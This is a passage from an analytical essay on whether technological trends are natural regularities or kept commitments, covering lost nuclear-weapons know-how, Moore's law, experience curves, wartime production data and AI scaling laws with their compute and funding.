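Later programmes had to solve many of these problems again. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. The British had some of the Los Alamos scientists, including Fuchs, and took five years. They never found a way to stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

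American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. The designers had a motive to say this, since many wanted to keep testing weapons and a test ban would look more dangerous if skill decayed without tests. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, confidence in the computer models rose as some experienced people left. A test after the pause showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

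The main objection is that people who had lost the skill would still know that a bomb can work. The first builders lacked that knowledge, which saves a great deal of doubt and wasted effort. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this objection. They also concede that some of the skills survive in the nuclear power industry and in work with conventional explosives, and that a group that managed to buy plutonium or enriched uranium might settle for a crude device. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor once argued that part of such a device could be built from kitchen mixing bowls, though he later endorsed a more cautious assessment.

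These objections refute the strong claim that the weapons could be lost beyond recovery, but not the weaker claim that lost skill would make rebuilding them slow. The United States later had this difficulty with a classified material, code-named Fogbank, which it needed in the 2000s to refurbish warheads for the Trident missile. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Engineers took years to produce it again, and then found that the original process had depended on an impurity its first makers had not known about.

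*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) builds on the idea by treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system, including its materials, institutions and skills. Control of materials has to come first, because a country with a stock of plutonium has much less to rebuild. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They thought that if a country had to produce new plutonium and also relearn the craft, other countries might have time to notice before it had a bomb.

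## How to tell a natural regularity from a kept commitment

The trends that stopped had believers and money behind them, as did the lasting ones, so it makes more sense to ask how much belief and money contributed in each case. A natural regularity is at one extreme, and its pace depends on materials and physical laws. A kept commitment is at the other, where people settle on a pace and put in whatever effort it takes to maintain it. Steady demand is another possible explanation, since customers who buy more every year can pay for steady progress without anyone holding to a schedule.

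| | Supercomputer speed | Missile accuracy | Moore's law | Processor clock speed | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the target? | Designers, from a shared estimate | The Air Force and guidance engineers | Moore, later industry committees | Intel and the industry roadmap | The Atomic Energy Commission, through its forecasts |
| What did people measure? | Calculations per second | CEP | Components per chip | Cycles per second | Generating capacity |
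| Did the measure change? | Some figures are for peak speed, others for actual speed | No | Repeatedly | No | No |
| Did effort rise? | Yes, with revenue | Probably, but no full accounts exist | Yes, steeply | Yes, in the same laboratories | Yes, and so did the cost of each plant |
| What did groups without the target do? | IBM aimed for a hundredfold gain in 1956 | Makers of aircraft systems stopped at the accuracy they needed | No clear comparison | No clear comparison | No clear comparison; France had its own target |
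| How did the trend end? | Machines built from ordinary microprocessors overtook it | It slowed after the Cold War | It has slowed, and cost per transistor has stopped falling | Heat stopped it in 2004 | Orders stopped in 1978 as demand slowed and costs rose |

The missile and clock-speed columns are the most informative. The comparison with aircraft gyroscopes shows that the technology alone did not determine how fast missile accuracy improved. The stall in clock speeds shows that belief is not enough to keep a trend going. Nuclear power is harder to interpret because France and the United States differed in both ownership and regulation.

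The cases suggest some questions to ask about any steady trend:

- Has the measure stayed the same? If a curve is straight only because people keep changing what they count, there is no constant rate to explain.
- How much effort did each step take? If effort had to keep rising, somebody had to keep deciding to raise it.
- What did people do who had the same technology but no such target? The comparison works best if their customers wanted similar things, which airlines and the Air Force did not.
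- Did designers start from the target or from what they could build? Neil Lincoln said that he started from the target. Documents from the time are better evidence than later interviews.
- What happened after a delay? People who are keeping a commitment try to get back on schedule. Chip makers found a stopgap when extreme ultraviolet lithography was late, but they never caught up with the 1994 roadmap's schedule for memory capacity.
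- What gave way first at the end? Heat stopped clock speeds while the roadmap still showed them rising, whereas 157-nanometre lithography ended when Intel withdrew its support.

### The research behind each doubling

Economists have measured the effort behind Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

$$g = \alpha S$$

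For microchips, $g$ is the growth rate of density, $S$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ is their productivity. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper treats $g$ as roughly constant, so $\alpha$ must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier value. At that productivity, the original number of researchers would need about 36 years to double density instead of two.

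The "number of researchers" is a measure based on research spending, not a headcount, as an OECD chapter explains. That spending also pays for equipment and materials. Including them is an advantage when studying Moore's law, because chip research needs very expensive machines.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to describing ideas as "harder to find" because this treats constant exponential growth as normal. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one had. On that view, it is not surprising that the later doubling took 25 times as many researchers, the figure in the earlier version. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but keeping to a two-year doubling still took a large increase in research.

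Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the wider claim that research productivity is falling, using 45 years of data on patenting by American firms. They find that the average number of patents per unit of research input has risen, and that firms' growth has declined after allowing for growth in their patents. Patents vary greatly in importance, so a rising count is compatible with each step in chip density requiring more research. But according to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the method of Bloom and colleagues outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

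Density also overstates what the research achieved. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm analysed software benchmarks and found that improvement in microprocessor performance slowed sharply after 2000. Research productivity must therefore have fallen even further when measured by performance.

These results show that Moore's law depended on a growing amount of work. They don't show that belief in the law caused the work. Suppose that research productivity falls as density $A$ rises:

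$$\alpha = kA^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = kSA^{-\beta}$$

Growth is then steady only if $S$ grows $\beta$ times as fast as $A$. Research grew 18-fold over about 43 years, or 7 per cent a year, while density grew by about 35 per cent a year (both compounded continuously), so $\beta$ is about 0.2. Each doubling of density took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before.

Chip makers might have chosen the pace of doubling and raised their research budgets to hold it. Or they might have spent a fixed share of their growing revenue on research, as Cray Research did, and got a steady doubling without aiming for one. The long-run totals look the same either way. Slumps could distinguish the two explanations, because a firm that spends a fixed share cuts research when its revenue falls, while a firm keeping to a schedule spends a larger share of revenue on research until it has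 caught up.

### Time trends and experience curves

Comparing many technologies runs into a similar problem. The experience curve that Wally Rhines applied to transistors, in which cost falls with each doubling of total output, goes back to the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. He proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936, and it is known as Wright's law. A generalized Moore's law instead makes cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. With $x$ for cumulative production, the two are

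$$\text{Moore: } c = Be^{-mt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = Dx^{-w}$$

Moore's version is a time trend and Wright's is a conditional regularity, so telling them apart ought to settle a good deal.

Usually nobody can, for a reason that the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, $x = x_0e^{gt}$, where $g$ is now the growth rate of production, then $t = \frac{1}{g}\ln(x/x_0)$. Putting this into Moore's formula gives

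$$c = B\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every three years and cost halves every six. Cost then falls by 11 per cent a year and by 29 per cent with each doubling of production, and both descriptions fit the data perfectly. Their predictions would differ only if production stopped growing exponentially.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these formulas and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each year in the data, they fitted each formula to the earlier years only and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and experience fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

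The data supported Sahal's explanation, since production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case and the measured $w$ was close to $m/g$. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law produced a large error, the other usually produced a similar error in the same direction.

Such databases are poorly suited to finding out what happens when people abandon a technology. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which would have excluded any technology that its makers soon abandoned. Annual production also rarely fell much in their data.

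The results do weaken one argument for the self-fulfilling prophecy, which is that such regular progress must need a special explanation. Beer got cheaper along a roughly exponential curve too, and brewers are unlikely to have organized around a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found exponential declines in cost, at very different rates, across 53 technologies. They modelled each as a random walk with drift, which in its simplest form is

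$$\ln c_{t+1} = \ln c_t - \mu + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\mu$ is the usual yearly improvement and $\varepsilon$ is that year's luck. Nothing in this model pulls the cost back to its old line after a bad year. An industry that was keeping to a schedule should instead tend to catch up, so its costs or component counts should fit the model less well than beer does.

The same data help answer an objection by Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, who argue in Communications of the ACM that self-fulfilment is "too weak" to explain Moore's law. Like Kevin Kelly, they ask why it doesn't work for other technologies. Drivers might wish for a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, but engineers have no way to build one. A chip consists of vast numbers of simple, nearly identical parts, and engineers can double the number by shrinking them. This explains well why chips could improve so much. But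 Denning and Lewis also write that exponential growth seems to be unique to computing and information technologies, and the studies of 53 and 62 technologies contradict them. Chips stand out for how fast and how long they improved, and both required ever more research.

### Evidence that effort matters less

The most direct challenge to an explanation based on effort comes from Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. They found that performance followed an exponential trend over time in all 28 areas of technology they studied. With the number of patents as the measure of effort, fewer than half of the areas showed an equally good relation between effort and performance. Performance kept growing exponentially even where the number of patents did not. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) takes this to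 suggest that Moore's law is fundamental over the long term and independent of effort.

That conclusion goes too far. A steady flow of patents still takes work, so the finding shows at most that effort did not have to grow exponentially. Counting patents in one field also leaves out work done in others. Supercomputer designers relied on chips that Honeywell had developed with Pentagon money, and a count of supercomputer patents would miss nearly all of that work. Economists who measured research spending directly, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, found an enormous rise. Still, these objections probably don't account for all 28 areas, and in some of them a modest, steady effort may well have been enough.

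### Military production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost, because falling costs can also raise production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience has no effect and that cost falls by 3 per cent a year for outside reasons. Lower prices attract customers, which raises production by 3 per cent a year, and growth in people's incomes raises it by another 3 per cent. Cost then falls half as fast as production grows, and a graph will show a false experience curve in which each doubling of production appears to cut cost by 29 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus set out this problem in a general model.

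Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) avoided this problem in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* by studying American military production. Battlefield needs largely determined what the armed forces ordered, and output rose very steeply before levelling off or falling. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling.

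They collected three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with each product's cumulative production and how much with time alone.

| Data | Series used | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by War Department branch | 7 | 7% | 54% |

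Time and experience thus mattered about equally. This result is less certain for contract prices, because the effect of experience vanished when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend. Individual products also varied widely. An earlier study they cite found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the M-20.

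The share due to time includes everything that didn't depend on experience with the particular product, such as better machine tools or methods borrowed from other industries. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, so some of that share may be research. It would be a mistake to call the share "natural", because improvements that a maker of armoured cars puts down to time may be the result of other people's work.

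The study is good evidence that people can speed up progress by deciding to produce more, which would be impossible if progress depended only on time. It also suggests that closing one production line may not stop a technology, since about half of the improvement did not depend on experience with the product. But the study cannot test whether predictions of progress fulfil themselves, because the government was buying weapons to win a war and would have bought them whether or not it expected them to get cheaper.

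### Whether anything could refute the thesis

Critics can object that MacKenzie's argument fits every outcome, because it explains a trend that continues by people's belief in it and a trend that stops by their loss of belief or by physical limits.

Checking a forecaster's record can't settle this complaint. King and Mertens point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", because they come true. One has to find out how people used the forecast instead.

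The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) raised a related worry about MacKenzie's later book on finance, which he thought left room for ambiguity between strong and weak claims. Sociologists would tend to read it as debunking economics, while MacKenzie could truthfully tell economists that he had never said anything so strong. MacKenzie's work on technology has the same problem. He wrote that trends persist "in part because technologists and others believe they will be persistent". If "in part" can mean any amount, almost nothing could refute the sentence. Clock speeds have already refuted the stronger claim that belief is enough.

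The version worth testing lies between these. In this version, people who expected a particular rate changed their targets and spending enough to make the pace differ from what demand and materials would have produced anyway. The evidence would count against this if firms with quite different expectations had aimed for the same gains, if research spending had followed revenue through booms and slumps with no extra effort when progress fell behind, or if people had revised a well-known forecast without anyone changing their plans.

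Some evidence of this kind already exists. In 1975, Moore forecast when growth in components per chip would slow, but it slowed years earlier. Supercomputer speeds rose faster after the old consensus had weakened. Both findings limit the thesis because they suggest that belief had little effect on the overall pace of progress in chips in the mid-1970s or in supercomputers in the 1990s.

MacKenzie has also reported results that did not suit a social explanation. According to Martin's review of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie looked for the influence of the nuclear weapons laboratories on supercomputer design and found that they had encouraged fast arithmetic for scientific calculation, but that their influence was otherwise hard to see.

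MacKenzie's best evidence for the self-fulfilling prophecy could fail in the same way, because it rests heavily on Lincoln's recollections of the ETA 10. If the original design papers showed that Lincoln's team chose eight processors first and worked out the tenfold gain afterwards, MacKenzie would lose his clearest example of a designer who took his target from the trend.

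## AI scaling laws: what the equations say and why they hold

AI scaling laws are fitted equations that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute. They came from experiments such as training a small model and a large one in the same week, which lets researchers separate the effect of effort from the effect of time. Historians of missiles and chips struggle to do this because effort in those fields grew over time.

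A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a huge body of text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave a probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

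### The equations of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked with Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Their smallest model had 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their largest had 1.5 billion. When one input held a model back and the others were plentiful, the loss $L$ followed a power law:

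$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the training compute, assuming researchers split it optimally between a larger model and longer training. The fitted constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ have no deeper meaning, because their values depend on how text is split into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size.

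Kaplan's team also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists five of the largest models of the time. Four were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, although they ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters.

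Hoffmann's team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted a different equation:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The loss above $E$ is called the reducible loss.

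These fits implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied test collection.

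Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the 2020 error partly to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. The rate should fall to a low level by the end of training. Kaplan's team lowered it on the same schedule in every run, so a loss measured partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still too high. This made short training look less effective than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also small, and the best achievable loss follows a slightly different line for larger ones.

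The 2022 equation needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots on a published graph, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. One cause was rounding $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The published constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla had used.

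### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so $C \approx 6ND$. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out what follows if a developer always divides compute in the best way. Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate, and the equation simplifies to

$$L = E + KC^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

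where $K$ is a constant. If $\kappa$ is 0.05, ten times the compute leaves $10^{-0.05}$, or about 89 per cent, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, which is about a millionfold increase.

The figure of 0.05 comes from the 2020 equation, which has no floor, so the whole loss counts as reducible. In an equation with a floor, the reducible part is much smaller and shrinks faster.

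| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | none | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.076 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data | 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Reducible loss left after ten times the compute | 89% | 70% | 66% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 1,000,000 times | about 90 times | about 50 times |

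The total loss still falls slowly under the later equations, although the last row makes them look far more optimistic. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected equation gives a loss of just under 2, of which about 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would remove a third of that 0.16 and lower the total by less than 3 per cent. These percentages are rough because the estimate of the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

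### No date in the equation

These equations give the loss that would follow from a given amount of compute, regardless of when or whether a developer supplies it. They are conditional regularities, like the chemistry that turns coal and hydrogen into gasoline.

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, calculates how the time needed to reach a given loss depends on efficiency gains, which the scaling law leaves out. With a compute exponent of 0.048 and no floor, cutting the loss to 68 per cent of its starting value takes about 3,000 times the compute. For a developer with a constant supply of electricity, Lu's formula gives about 20 years if the compute from each unit of power doubles every two years, and about six years if it doubles every six months. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly people improve chips and software. A developer could also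 save time by buying both more chips and more power.

### Evidence that the regularity is natural

The 2020 power laws held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in model size and more than two in data. One laboratory produced these results without trying to keep up with a published trend. Kaplan and colleagues cite studies from 2001 that found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. The relation in AI was visible across most of its measured range before any industry organized around it, whereas most of the growth in chip density came after Moore's forecast.

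The scaling trend also survived a predicted breakdown. The 2020 advice called for adding so little data as compute grew that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss achievable with that data. Kaplan's team expected this to happen at around $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla used about $6 \times 10^{23}$, close to that point, and its success showed that developers could keep reducing loss by using more data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) report in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that loss continued to fall predictably in later and larger models.

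The internal shape of a Transformer hardly affects its loss. In the 2020 experiments, a model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. An older type of network, the LSTM, also improved with size, though it was worse than the Transformer at predicting tokens late in a passage. In the 2022 experiments, the estimated best split of compute between model size and training data was nearly the same for web text and computer code.

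Power laws also appear beyond language. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2017 study that found them in image, speech and text models, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* lists later work on video and mathematics. For models of molecules, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data. The exponents vary so much that researchers have to measure them again for each kind of data and model.

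### Where the exponents might come from

A good theory would be stronger evidence than any number of fits, because it would explain why the curve has this shape. But Kaplan and colleagues admitted they had no solid theory for any of their laws.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the geometry of data. A photograph of a face has many thousands of pixels, but faces vary in far fewer independent ways, such as lighting and angle. Call the number of independent ways $d$. A network with $N$ parameters can divide the range of possible inputs into roughly $N$ regions and fit a simple function in each. The width of a region is then proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. A straight-line fit has an error proportional to the square of that width, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so

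$$L \propto \left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

An exponent of 0.076 would mean that language varies in about 53 independent ways. The formula assumes plentiful data. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed it on artificial data whose dimension they could control, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) adds that this relationship holds only when the scarce input limits how finely the network can fit the data. For extremely wide networks, the theory instead gives a whole-number exponent, which is consistent with the chemistry models' exponent of 1 for model size.

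Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two properties of text. Tokens that are far apart are less closely related than neighbouring ones, and the strength of the relation falls with their distance $n$ roughly as $n^{-\rho}$. A sample of $D$ tokens contains random noise of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which hides any weaker relation. The greatest distance over which a model can learn anything is therefore about $n = D^{1/(2\rho)}$. Being able to use a longer stretch of text makes the next token easier to predict, and the avoidable uncertainty falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Together these give

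$$L - E \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\rho)}$$

For a collection of simple short stories, the measured values were $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\rho = 0.88$, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Results from small models trained on the same texts matched both predictions over most of the range tested.

The result is impressive because nobody adjusted a constant to make the prediction fit the loss curve. The prediction is slightly less independent than that suggests, since the team used trained language models to measure $\gamma$. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within reach, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks. Their tests covered relations over a few tokens to a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models can use more than 100,000. The derivation also assumes the power laws in language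 and does not explain them.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation based on how a network represents concepts internally. A model of width $m$ represents each token or concept as a direction in an $m$-dimensional space. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and they interfere with one another. Researchers call this crowding superposition. When many directions share the space as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. If this interference causes the reducible loss, doubling the width should halve that loss.

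Liu's team built a small model that compresses and reconstructs artificial data. The loss fell as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies when the model represented nearly all the features. If it represented only the most common ones, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. In four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the loss fell as $m^{-0.91}$. The number of parameters in the Chinchilla experiments grew roughly as $m^{2.5}$, so a width exponent of 1 implies a size exponent of 0.4, not far from the fitted value of 0.35.

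The comparison with real models treats each token as a single concept and provides little evidence about the processing between input and output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that matching exponents do not identify the mechanism. A more convincing experiment would vary the interference and test whether the loss changes as predicted.

These theories partly conflict. Sharma and Kaplan tie the exponent for model size to the data, while Liu's team make it nearly independent of the data, so at least one theory must be incomplete. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found power laws in models trained on random walks, which suggests that the data need not contain a power law. In October 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still called the reason for the power law unclear, and no theory has yet been tested at the scale of the largest models.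 Even so, unlike Moore's extrapolation, the text theory predicts a rate of improvement from measurements of the text.

### What experimenters contribute

Researchers also made several choices to straighten their curves. In 2020 Kaplan's team excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers from its parameter counts, because the trend was much cleaner without them. They left out single-layer models, which put a lump in the compute curve, and some large models that had not finished training. They also adjusted the compute figures to estimate what each run would have needed with an ideal batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). They reported that restoring the excluded models barely changed the fit for model size.

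The 2022 team drew one of its curves through the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, so poorly configured runs had no effect on it. Another fit gave little weight to outliers. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with unusually high losses, all large models trained on very little data. The laws therefore describe what competent developers can achieve, and a careless developer could easily use ten times as much compute and get a worse model.

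The curves also change with training practice. In the 2022 experiments, setting the learning-rate schedule more than 25 per cent longer than the training run made the loss clearly worse, and a better method of updating the parameters lowered it. Lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the results gave different forecasts. The findings applied only to models that saw their training text about once. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which careful selection of data made the loss fall faster than a power law. The curves are smooth partly because they measure loss, whereas scores on a test that marks whole answers right or wrong can jump.

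Experimenters arrange the conditions under which the scaling laws hold, but the laws are not social in the way that Moore's law was, because experimenters cannot choose the result that follows. The same is true of the ideal gas law, to which Kaplan and colleagues compare their equations. The pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume only if someone seals the container and keeps the temperature constant.

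The mistake of 2020 provides an accidental test of whether expectations can sustain a scaling relation. For two years, leading developers believed that extra compute should go mainly into larger models, and they spent heavily on that belief. If expectations could sustain the relation, the 2020 recipe should have remained the best one, but Chinchilla beat Gopher. The shared belief did help to hide the mistake, because companies that all trained on about 300 billion tokens learned little about what more data would do.

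Belief may have more influence when developers extend the curve. The 2020 rule for choosing a learning rate stopped working above 10 billion parameters, so larger models required new settings. An engineer who trusts the curve has reason to look for a mistake when a run does worse than predicted, and less reason to examine a run that matches the prediction. Such an engineer would help make the forecast come true, but only if the model were capable of reaching the predicted loss. Developers also improve their methods as well as adding compute, so a record of each year's best models is a poor test of a scaling law. A proper test would compare models of different sizes trained with equally good methods from the same period.

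### Loss and useful ability

Customers want a model that can write a program or answer a medical question, but the scaling laws don't predict whether a model can do either. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting unless loss can be linked to ability. They find the strong hypothesis interesting, but argue that it can't be tested because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

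They are right about the strong hypothesis in that general form. Forecasters can still make specific predictions about ability and be wrong. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent in March 2022. The loss equation had correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better than Gopher, but it could not have predicted the exam score.

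Small changes in loss can go with large changes in test scores. On one set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's, and its larger training set may have contained some of the test text. Yet its MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. Not everything improved with the lower loss, since the two models' unprompted text was about equally toxic.

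Some sudden gains come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from $0.8^{10}$, or 11 per cent, to $0.95^{10}$, or 60 per cent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 study in which apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared when answers received partial credit. The jump still matters to a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

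Developers can also improve a model's abilities after pretraining, without changing its pretraining loss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from this later work, which includes further training for particular tasks and letting a model do more computation before it answers. The extra computation has helped most with complex problems in mathematics, software and science. They add that using more compute for pretraining still improves models. Researchers have found similar regularities in these later stages but, Lu notes, have not agreed on an equation for them.

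## AI progress over time: the spending and research behind the trend

A scaling law becomes a trend over time when developers use more training compute each year and find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Both cost money, so AI keeps improving at a steady rate only if someone keeps funding them.

### From a scaling law to a yearly rate

Suppose that training compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor $h$. A developer who needs half as many operations for the same result is in the same position as one with twice the compute, so the two factors multiply. Researchers call the product of compute and efficiency "effective compute". If the reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power $-\kappa$, the time it takes to halve is

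$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa \ln(gh)}$$

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the effective compute. If neither compute nor efficiency grows, the loss will not halve. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency stays the same, halving the loss takes about 15 years. If efficiency also grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the loss halves in about five years.

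| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Halving time, exponent 0.05 | Halving time, exponent 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 5 years | 1.4 years |
| none | 6-fold | 8 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | none | 15 years | 4.2 years |
| none | none | never | never |

The last column uses the corrected exponent from the Chinchilla experiments. The growth rates are illustrative, but the table shows how much the timing of progress depends on the resources people put in.

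When effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall by the same amount every year, the growth rate of effective compute would have to keep rising.

The two inputs are also hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about \$7 billion on computing in 2024, with more going to experiments than to the final training of released models. A company that stopped buying chips would therefore probably find fewer efficiency improvements.

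### Who pays for the compute

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about \$295 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend \$490 billion to \$520 billion that year, about 1.7 times as much. If spending on chips grows 1.7-fold, each dollar must buy about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before for compute to grow 2.5-fold. AI developers rely on chip makers for that improvement, much as supercomputer designers once did.

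Developers without such revenues raise money from investors. OpenAI raised \$122 billion in one round, at a valuation of \$852 billion, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI Closes \$122B Round at \$852B Valuation*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spend about \$1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, an average of \$175 billion a year. He expected annualized revenue to reach a little over \$20 billion by the end of 2025 and hundreds of billions by 2030. The commitments make sense only if revenue grows roughly as he forecast.

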